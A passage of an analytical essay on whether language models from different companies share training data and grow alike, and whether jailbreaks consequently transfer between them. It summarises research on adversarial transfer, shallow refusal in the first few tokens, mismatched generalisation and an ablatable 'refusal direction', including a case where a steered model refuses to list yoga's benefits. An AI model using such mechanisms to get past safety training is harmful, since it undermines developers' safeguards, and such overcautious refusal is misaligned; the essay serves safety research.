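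None of these accusations involves one large US company distilling another's models, so they provide no evidence that models such as Claude and GPT share a teacher.

### Preference and safety datasets

Open preference datasets can spread one company's judgements to many others, because a company's model writes the answers and a person or another model decides which is better.

Anthropic released an early and influential shared dataset, HH-RLHF, in 2022. It contains about 170,000 pairs of answers, some of which are about avoiding harm. Anthropic's models wrote the answers, and paid workers chose between them. In 2023, Meta reported using the dataset to train the reward models that scored Llama 2's answers. Meta combined about 1.4 million comparisons of its own with about 1.5 million public ones, and Anthropic's pairs made up only about 6% of the total.

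UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers to each. The answers come from 17 models, including some of OpenAI's, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored them. Hugging Face used the dataset to train Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to train Tülu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2. Both chat models were therefore trained using GPT-4's scores, even though their base models came from different developers.

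The safety examples in Tülu 3 include data from WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. OpenAI's models wrote many of the prompts and answers in those two datasets, so a model trained on them partly learns to refuse the way OpenAI's models did. This is the closest documented case of developers sharing the part of training that teaches refusal.

However, these models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the examples don't show that the developers of today's leading models use the same datasets. In its 2024 account of Llama 3, Meta already emphasised preference data that its own annotators had produced by comparing answers from Meta's models. Large companies can afford to collect such data, and they can learn where their models fail from the conversations of millions of users. Open datasets probably matter most to smaller developers and to people who adapt open-weight models.

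### Methods

The general sequence of post-training is public, and many developers follow some version of it. OpenAI described the best-known early version in 2022. After supervised fine-tuning, it trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the chat model to produce answers the reward model scored highly. In the same year, Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers. This AI feedback replaces much of the human labelling. OpenAI later described training its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules so that they can reason about the rules before answering.

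In 2023, researchers at Stanford introduced a simpler way to use preference pairs, direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. Meta used it for Llama 3, and the Tülu 3 recipe uses it too. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

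Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this stage of training, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ can move from $\pi_0$.

Two companies can use this formula with different prompts, answers, choices between those answers and starting models. If one company labels a refusal as the better answer to a prompt and the other labels it as the worse one, the same method will train their models in opposite directions. A shared method could still create a common weakness if it had a flaw that appeared regardless of the data. But companies' use of the same method is much weaker evidence of shared refusals than their use of the same pairs would be.

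### Closed developers and the trend

Developers of open-weight models differ in how much they disclose about training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and code along with its models, so researchers can measure what those models share with other equally open models. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published weights and descriptions of their methods but not their full training data. Researchers can examine how these models behave, but they have to infer most of the training data.

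Outsiders know even less about closed models. OpenAI reported in 2020 that filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 did not describe how it had built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety. Closed models probably still learn from Common Crawl or similar crawls of the same pages, since Visokay and colleagues describe filtered Common Crawl text as training material for today's most widely used models. Their developers keep the proportions, the filters and almost all of the safety data secret.

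Licensed data can reduce overlap, but only if the licence is exclusive. OpenAI has signed agreements with publishers such as News Corp and Axel Springer. Reddit, though, licensed the same user posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024.

There is stronger evidence that developers' training data overlaps substantially than that the overlap is growing. Visokay and colleagues measured a rise in the share of web pages with AI text, using the same method over seven years. The comparisons of web collections each cover only one point in time, and no comparable series tracks how much text different companies' training sets have in common. Companies have disclosed too little about their preference data for anyone to tell whether they share more of it than they did in 2023.

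Distillation may well have increased. Anthropic's figure for Alibaba alone is nearly twice its total for the three developers it accused in February. But the figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, and it was improving its detection during the same period. Distillation could also become harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide, and Anthropic is working on making Claude's outputs less useful as training data.

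## Are models from different developers becoming more alike?

Outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data, but they can compare the models trained on it. If premise 2 is right, models from different companies should resemble each other, and more so as their training overlaps more. Researchers have checked whether models make the same mistakes, offer the same ideas and have similar representations. Most compared models at a single point in time, so their results are better evidence that models are alike than that they are becoming more alike.

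### The same wrong answers

Two good models agree on most exam questions because both are right. Their mistakes are better evidence of how alike they are, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly.

They used two public leaderboards. One is run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and includes many models fine-tuned by the public. The other, Stanford's HELM, also includes closed models, and its 71 entries come from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four, so two models choosing at random among the wrong options would pick the same one more often on HELM.

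| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Matching wrong answers expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Actual matching wrong answers | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of high accuracy in both models | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

(The effects come from a regression, which estimates each one while holding the others fixed. "High" accuracy means one standard deviation above the average.)

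Shared ancestry explains only a small part of the matching. The Hugging Face regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different base architectures, still match about 40% of the time, three times the chance level. More accurate models from different companies also match more often. On HELM, two highly accurate models from different companies would match on about 74% of their shared mistakes.

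However, a regression can only account for ancestry that companies disclose. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If there is one, the regression has counted the resulting similarity as similarity between independent companies.

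The team also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because any error in a human rating shifts both models' deviations in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, two models with unrelated errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

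### Adjusting for accuracy

The overall agreement between two models tends to rise with their accuracy, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

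$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each chooses at random according to its own probabilities. For a single question, that is the sum of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over the options $o$, where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to an option. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and every question has $m$ options, then

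$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both make the same mistake, assuming mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and its maximum is 1.

For example, suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions and always give full probability to a single option. If each is right half the time, their expected agreement is 33% and their CAPA is 0.63. If each is right 80% of the time, those figures become 65% and 0.28.

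Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. Question difficulty explained little of this rise, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

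The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests, than among base models. In a smaller comparison of three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, Falcon3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 had a CAPA of 0.04 in their base versions and 0.17 in their instruction-tuned versions. For Falcon3 and Mistral, CAPA was 0.02 in the base versions and 0.16 in the instruction-tuned versions. The researchers suggest that the developers may have used similar instruction datasets. If so, post-training made these companies' models more alike, although the opposing view holds that post-training keeps them different.

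But CAPA has a quirk that affects this comparison. Two copies of a model that always spreads its probability evenly over the options get a CAPA of 0, even though they are identical, because $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ are then equal. CAPA can therefore rise just because models become more confident, and instruction tuning often makes them more confident. Goel and colleagues also tried a version that uses only each model's first choice, and it rose with accuracy in much the same way. The quirk therefore doesn't explain the overall trend, but it may explain some of the gap between base and instruction-tuned models. (A different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend with accuracy.)

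### Tempting mistakes

Both studies calculate chance agreement as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. But real exams often contain a wrong option that looks right, which can lead models with nothing in common to agree a lot.

If one of a question's nine wrong options accounts for 60% of all mistakes and the other eight account for 5% each, two models that err independently will pick the same wrong option 38% of the time when both are wrong (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²). That is close to the 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard and far above the 11% expected if all nine options were equally attractive.

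Tempting wrong answers could also explain why more accurate models match more often. A more accurate model can rule out the implausible options, so more of its mistakes fall on the plausible one. If that option attracted 75% of mistakes instead of 60%, the matching rate would rise to 57%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers closer to the right one, and that their measure doesn't adjust for this.

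In that case the models would make the same mistakes, but because of the exam rather than their shared training. Researchers could find out how much of the agreement comes from the exam by checking how often people who take it choose the same wrong options.

### The same ideas

A request for a metaphor or a slogan has no single right answer, so similar responses are more surprising. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, chose 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

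The average cosine similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise the same imaginary iPhone cases.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Responses to different requests have a cosine of only about 0.11, but that baseline is too low, because any two sensible responses to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original project's models. They compared responses that used different ideas to answer the same request, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median cosine was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they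 sorted the responses into ideas. The least similar pairs of models in the original study, at 0.71, therefore gave responses about as similar as two responses with different ideas typically are.

Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity. In the original study, 61% of pairs of responses that the same model gave to the same request had a cosine similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. The 61% figure shows that models repeat themselves, but it doesn't measure similarity between different models.

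Jiang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that, on average, about eight different models had written them. That number is hard to interpret too. It would be 1 if each model's responses were completely distinct from the other models' responses, and about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote a response.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have made this comparison since ancient Greece, though, so the models may reflect what people write. Responses about time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested. The team tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

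In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The tests asked for chains of associated words, lists of unrelated words, and unusual uses for objects such as a fork. The statistical comparison used seven models from separate developers. The models' responses were much more similar to one another than the people's were, even after the researchers allowed for differences in format. Telling the models to be more creative increased their variety slightly, but people's responses still varied more.

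This is good evidence that models from different companies have a narrower range of ideas than people do, but it doesn't show that the range is getting narrower. The 102 people also had different lives to draw on, whereas the seven models had probably learned from much of the same writing.

*IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Some prompts made models' individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different providers' models stayed close together and leaned heavily towards digital technology. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper about legal judgments, links such similarity to overlapping web data and fine-tuning, and to the shared goal of predicting the next token. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments with metaphors and creativity tests don't distinguish between them. Jiang and colleagues say they don't know the causes, but suggest shared data pipelines or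 training on synthetic text as possibilities.

The similarity also depends on the prompt. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, the most common idea accounted for 48% of classifiable responses to a plain request, but about 35% when the prompt asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Many jailbreaks are also unusual prompts, so similarity on ordinary requests may overstate how similarly models respond to jailbreaks.

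### Similar representations

Models could also be alike internally. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the representations of different neural networks are converging. They show that as image models and language models get larger, their representations become more similar in which examples they place close together and which they place far apart. They argue that this happens because all the models learn from data about the same world and are approaching the same statistical model of it, which they liken to Plato's ideal reality.

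If they are right, premise 2 is only partly correct. Models would be growing more alike, but mainly because they are getting better at modelling the same world, so even models trained on completely separate data would converge. That would weaken the link between shared data and similarity, and a company couldn't keep its model different just by keeping its data private.

Researchers can't compare two models' vectors directly, because each model has its own set of dimensions. They compare neighbours instead. The mutual nearest-neighbour measure takes a set of $n$ items, finds the $k$ items closest to each one in model A and in model B, and averages the overlap:

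$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of item $i$'s nearest neighbours in the two models. A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both, and 0 means that no item has any neighbour in common. Here is an example with six words and $k = 2$:

| Word | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
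| river | lake, boat | lake, bank | 1 |
| lake | river, boat | river, boat | 2 |
| boat | river, lake | river, lake | 2 |
| bank | loan, coin | loan, river | 1 |
| loan | bank, coin | bank, coin | 2 |
| coin | bank, loan | bank, loan | 2 |

The models differ only in whether they place "bank" near "river". They share 10 of 12 neighbours, which gives a score of 0.83. Random neighbours would give 0.4, because each word has only five possible neighbours. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 items and $k = 10$, so their chance level was about 0.01.

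The measure doesn't depend on how far apart the neighbours are. If the water words in model A were ten times further from the money words, the score would stay the same.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that many similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing real in common. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded between the two models, recalculated the score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the convergence mostly disappeared in measures that compare the overall arrangement of the vectors. The models' vectors still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the mutual nearest-neighbour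 score was among the scores that kept a clear upward trend with model size.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison between images and text with about a million items instead of 1,024, and finds a weaker relationship between a language model's performance and its similarity to an image model. A spaniel's nearest neighbour may be any other dog among 1,024 pictures, but is probably another spaniel among a million, so two models must match in much finer detail to get the same score.

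*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that some of the apparent alignment between models may come from a growing number of possible chance correlations rather than from a shared model of reality.

Much of this debate is about whether language models resemble image models, which is a harder test than whether two language models resemble each other. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence about similarity between language models, including work on translating one model's embeddings into another's. But all these measures require access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't use them to compare the models behind Claude and ChatGPT.

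### Is the similarity growing?

More accurate models make more similar mistakes, and newer models are generally more accurate. This does not necessarily mean that models are converging over time, since a small new model may be no more accurate than a large old one.

Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data comes closest to separating the two, because it includes each model's generation as well as its accuracy. With accuracy held constant, moving both models one standard deviation later in generation added only 0.6 points to the matching rate, compared with 5.0 points for the same increase in accuracy. Even this small effect is less certain than it appears in the regression, because the 60,726 pairs all come from the same 349 models and so aren't independent. In the résumé test, whether a model was its company's latest made no detectable difference.

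So if models' mistakes are becoming more similar over time, most of the change probably comes from rising accuracy. Premise 2 predicts that growing overlap in training will make two models of a given accuracy match more often in 2026 than equally accurate models did in 2023. The 0.6 points are the closest thing to a test of this, and they give it little support. But the newest models in the résumé test date from late 2024, before most of the distillation that US companies complained about in 2026.

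Similarity on exams also may not extend to refusals. Every company wants its model to give the right answer to a chemistry question, so all of them train towards the same target, whereas each company sets its own policy on what to refuse. Refusals could also be more alike than exam answers, if two developers used different web text but the same public safety examples. (Later experiments test whether similar models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.)

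A proper time series would follow a fixed list of independent developers and test their current models at regular intervals. The questions would have to stay the same, stay private so that no developer could train on them, and be hard enough that the best models still made mistakes. The researchers would also need people's answers to the same questions, to show how tempting each wrong option is.

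Researchers could compare equally accurate models from different years. The recent models would probably have to be small. Suppose two companies' models, each with 70% accuracy, gave the same wrong answer to 45% of the questions they both got wrong in 2023, and that this share was 60% for equally accurate models from the same companies in 2026. Something other than accuracy would then have made the companies' models more alike.

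Researchers could use the series to study jailbreaks only if it also included a set of requests near the limits of what companies allow, with a record of how often each model refuses each request. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard organisers to track correlations between models continuously. That would be easy for exam questions, since leaderboards already collect the answers. Refusals are harder to track because companies put filters around their closed models, and only the companies can let researchers test the models without the filters.

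## Why similar models might fail to the same input

Greater similarity between developers' models will make jailbreaks transfer more only if similar models fail to the same inputs (premise 3). The theory behind this premise comes mostly from work on image classifiers, where researchers knew of transferable attacks about a decade before anyone jailbroke a chatbot.

### Predictive but fragile features

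Changing a photo too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Researchers call the changed photo an adversarial example. An example made for one classifier often fools others, even if they have a different architecture or were trained on a separate sample of images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two possible labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

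$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still matches the label after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\,\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features that image classifiers learn are predictive but fragile. For example, a faint texture might predict "dog" quite reliably even though an invisible change to the image can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, including the fragile ones. Two classifiers trained on similar images will tend to learn the same fragile features, so a change that reverses them fools both.

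To test this, the researchers slightly altered photos from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, so that an ordinary classifier assigned each photo to a randomly chosen wrong class. They then labelled each photo with that class. To a person, the photos look mislabelled, with dogs labelled "ship" or "frog". Yet a new classifier trained only on these photos correctly identified 63.3% of unaltered photos, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned almost entirely from fragile features, because the visible content of its training photos no longer matched the labels.

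A further experiment links these features to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a similar mislabelled dataset, made with a classifier called ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from ResNet-50's fragile features were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by its adversarial examples. The experiment tested only five architectures, and the researchers accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful.

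If this account also applies to language models, two companies' models could share a weakness without training on the same documents. Fragile features occur throughout a type of data, so separate samples of English web text could teach both models the same ones. The measured overlap between the companies' training files would then understate how much their models have in common.

### Weak targets and similar targets

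Similarity is only part of what makes an attack transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyse the problem using gradients. A classifier's gradient at an input is a vector that points in the direction in which a small change increases its error fastest, and its length shows how fast. Suppose an attacker can move the input by at most a distance $\varepsilon$ and follows the source model's gradient. To a first approximation, the target model's error then increases by

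$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The length of $g$ measures how fragile the target is, and $\cos\theta$ measures how similar the two models are at that input. A target with a gradient of length 4 and a cosine of 0.25 suffers exactly as much as a target with a gradient of length 1 that is perfectly aligned with the source. An attack can therefore transfer well to a model that barely resembles the source, as long as that model is weak.

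Demontis and colleagues add a third factor: how irregular the source model's error is. If the error has many small peaks, the attacker may settle on one that exists only in that model, so attacks built on simpler models often transfer better. They confirmed the analysis on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, using classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

Jailbreaks differ from these attacks in how the input can be changed and in what counts as a failure. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount, and a jailbreak may completely rewrite a request. A classifier that calls a dog a cat is wrong by anyone's standard, but a chat model that answers a forbidden question may answer it competently. It has failed because its developer wanted a refusal, and developers differ on what their models should refuse.

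### Same function, different coordinates

There is a simple argument that two models can share every weakness even if their internals look nothing alike. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed it to explain why text jailbreaks transfer between models while image jailbreaks apparently do not. They start with a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers, then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

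$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The second network describes the same information in different coordinates. Let $Q$ be an invertible matrix, such as a rotation, and define the second network's representation and weights as

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T}w$$

The two changes cancel, so the second network's output is the same as the first's:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w^{T}Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x)$$

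Now suppose that an attacker changes the input to $x+\delta$. The equation above holds for every input, including this one, so

$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

Any input that fools one network therefore fools the other to exactly the same degree.

Suppose instead that the attacker reaches inside the networks and adds a vector $d$ to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot d$. For the second network,

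$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x) + d\big) = f(x) + w\cdot(Qd)$$

so its output changes by $w\cdot(Qd)$. The two networks suffer equally only if $w\cdot(Qd) = w\cdot d$. For that to be true of every $d$, $w^{T}Q$ would have to equal $w^{T}$, which is not the case for most matrices.

The table shows an example with two-number representations, where $Q$ is a quarter-turn.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
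|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Representation of the original input | (3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Output | 7 | 7 |
| Representation of an altered input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Original representation plus (−2, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, −4) |
| Output | 2 | 7 |

Changing the input lowers both networks' outputs from 7 to 2. Adding (−2, −1) to the representation also lowers network 1's output from 7 to 2 but doesn't change network 2's.

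Gupta and colleagues also calculate what happens when $Q$ is a random rotation and the attacker applies the internal change that works best on the first network. That change is as likely to move the second network in the opposite direction as in the harmful one. The average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters, that is 1.2%. The chance that the effect exceeds a tenth of the original, in either direction, is at most about 3 in a billion.

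This removes one objection to premise 3, since two companies' models can share jailbreaks without sharing internal coordinates. But the proof assumes that the two networks give the same output for every possible input. Real models from different companies don't, and whether they respond alike to jailbreak attempts is the question in dispute. The researchers also note that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

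### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the proof. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Changes to the input images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that the researchers had not used to make them. Changes to the internal representations worked much less well on other classifiers, although changes to the earliest layer they tested sometimes transferred, perhaps because the representations have not diverged much at that layer. Using up to seven classifiers to make an attack did not noticeably improve transfer.

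The next test used eight language models in three groups. The models in each group had representations of the same size, so the researchers could feed them the same internal vectors in place of words. Vectors that jailbroke one model mostly failed to jailbreak the others. The evidence is weaker here because repeated attempts on the same model gave very different results, and the paper relies on a 2023 study for text attacks on ordinary language models.

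Internal attacks did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model saved during fine-tuning on three datasets. The representations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Fine-tuning had barely changed the coordinates, so the versions nearly met the condition in the proof.

The most relevant result comes from text attacks on 16 language models that another project had fitted with image components. The team gave the models no images, developed each attack on two of them and tried it on the other 14. Some attacks worked as well on a new model as on the two used to develop them, but a single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Using text evidently makes it possible for attacks to transfer between models, but they don't do so reliably.

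Attacks also seemed to transfer better to models built on the same family of language models as the source models, while the type of image component seemed to make little difference. But some of the 16 models had the same underlying model, so the cause could be shared weights rather than shared training data.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

The theory so far treats a model as a single function learned from data. But refusals come from a small, late part of training, which could give different developers' models the same weaknesses even if their base models had little in common.

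*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a jailbreak creates a situation in which the model can avoid harm only by acting against its other goals. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some unusual inputs that it never learned to refuse.

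The researchers designed attacks around these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. These models are long obsolete, so the rate is weak evidence about current products. But it does show that in 2023, attacks based on the same two ideas worked on models from two companies with separate safety data.

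Every developer wants a model that is both helpful and safe, so competing objectives could cause a similar weakness in all their models, whatever data they use. Mismatched generalisation, where a model understands inputs that its safety training didn't cover, depends much more on the data. Suppose two companies' models understand the same 10 kinds of unusual input, and each company's safety examples cover 6 of them. The models share all 4 gaps if both companies use the same public examples, but only 1.6 on average if each company covers 6 kinds at random (10 × 0.4 × 0.4).

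Better base models could also create more shared gaps without more shared data. If both models come to understand 15 kinds of input while each model's safety examples still cover a random 6, each has 9 gaps, and they share 5.4 of them on average. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models could make mismatched generalisation worse, and argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the models they protect. Developers have since expanded their safety training, so shared gaps may not have grown in this way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found support for mismatched generalisation in attacks that combined several known techniques.

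### Refusal in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identified a more specific weakness that the usual training methods may produce on their own. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 began its answer with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Google's Gemma began with the same phrase 96.7% of the time.

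These openings alone were enough to prevent most harmful answers. When the researchers made the base models, which had no safety training, begin with the most effective stock refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore succeed in tests by changing only the first few tokens of a model's answers.

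To find out whether it had done so, the team compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's at every position $k$ of a harmful answer:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that position, and the sum covers every token $v$ that could come next. $D_k$ is zero if the two models make the same predictions. In both companies' models, $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once an answer passed the point where a refusal would normally come, the chance of a harmful continuation rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

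Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. Both explanations apply to any company that uses these methods, whatever its policy or training examples.

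*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) strengthens this argument with a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The theorem assumes that a base model given a long enough piece of an answer tends to continue it in the same way. If so, both methods have little effect on predictions late in an answer. The first training step leaves those predictions nearly unchanged, so the assumption still roughly holds at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to later steps.

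But the weakness isn't inevitable. Qi and colleagues reduced it by adding training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples. In three models, it reduced the likelihood of unsafe answers more than standard training did at nearly every token position. Its total effect was about three times as large, and its effect on tokens 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as large. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies, which moves most of the effect of training away from the opening words of the reply.

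If all companies had kept the standard method, they would probably all still have this weakness. But several remedies now exist, so companies may have fixed it to different degrees and in different ways.

### A direction for refusal

Models from different developers also seemed to have a common internal mechanism for refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they averaged the representations of harmful requests, averaged the representations of harmless ones, and took the difference:

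$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(\text{harmful}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a(\text{harmless}_j)$$

Here $a$ is the model's representation at a chosen layer and position. When the researchers erased the part of it along this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

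Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 models, but they had to find it separately in each one. Gupta and colleagues proved that a vector from one model usually means nothing in another model's coordinates. So although the finding seems to strongly support common weaknesses, it doesn't show that a prompt that suppresses refusal in one model will do so in another.

To study what makes attacks transfer, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 automated attacks on each of four small or older models. Requests that strongly activated a model's refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, and attacks that pushed the representation further from that direction transferred better. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether an attack made for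 one would work on the other. Attacks also transferred better from a Llama model with stronger safety training to a weaker Qwen model than from Qwen to Llama. These results suggest that powerful attacks transfer partly because they push further than they need to on the original model. An attack that barely gets past one model's refusal would probably fail on a stricter model, or on one that it affects less.

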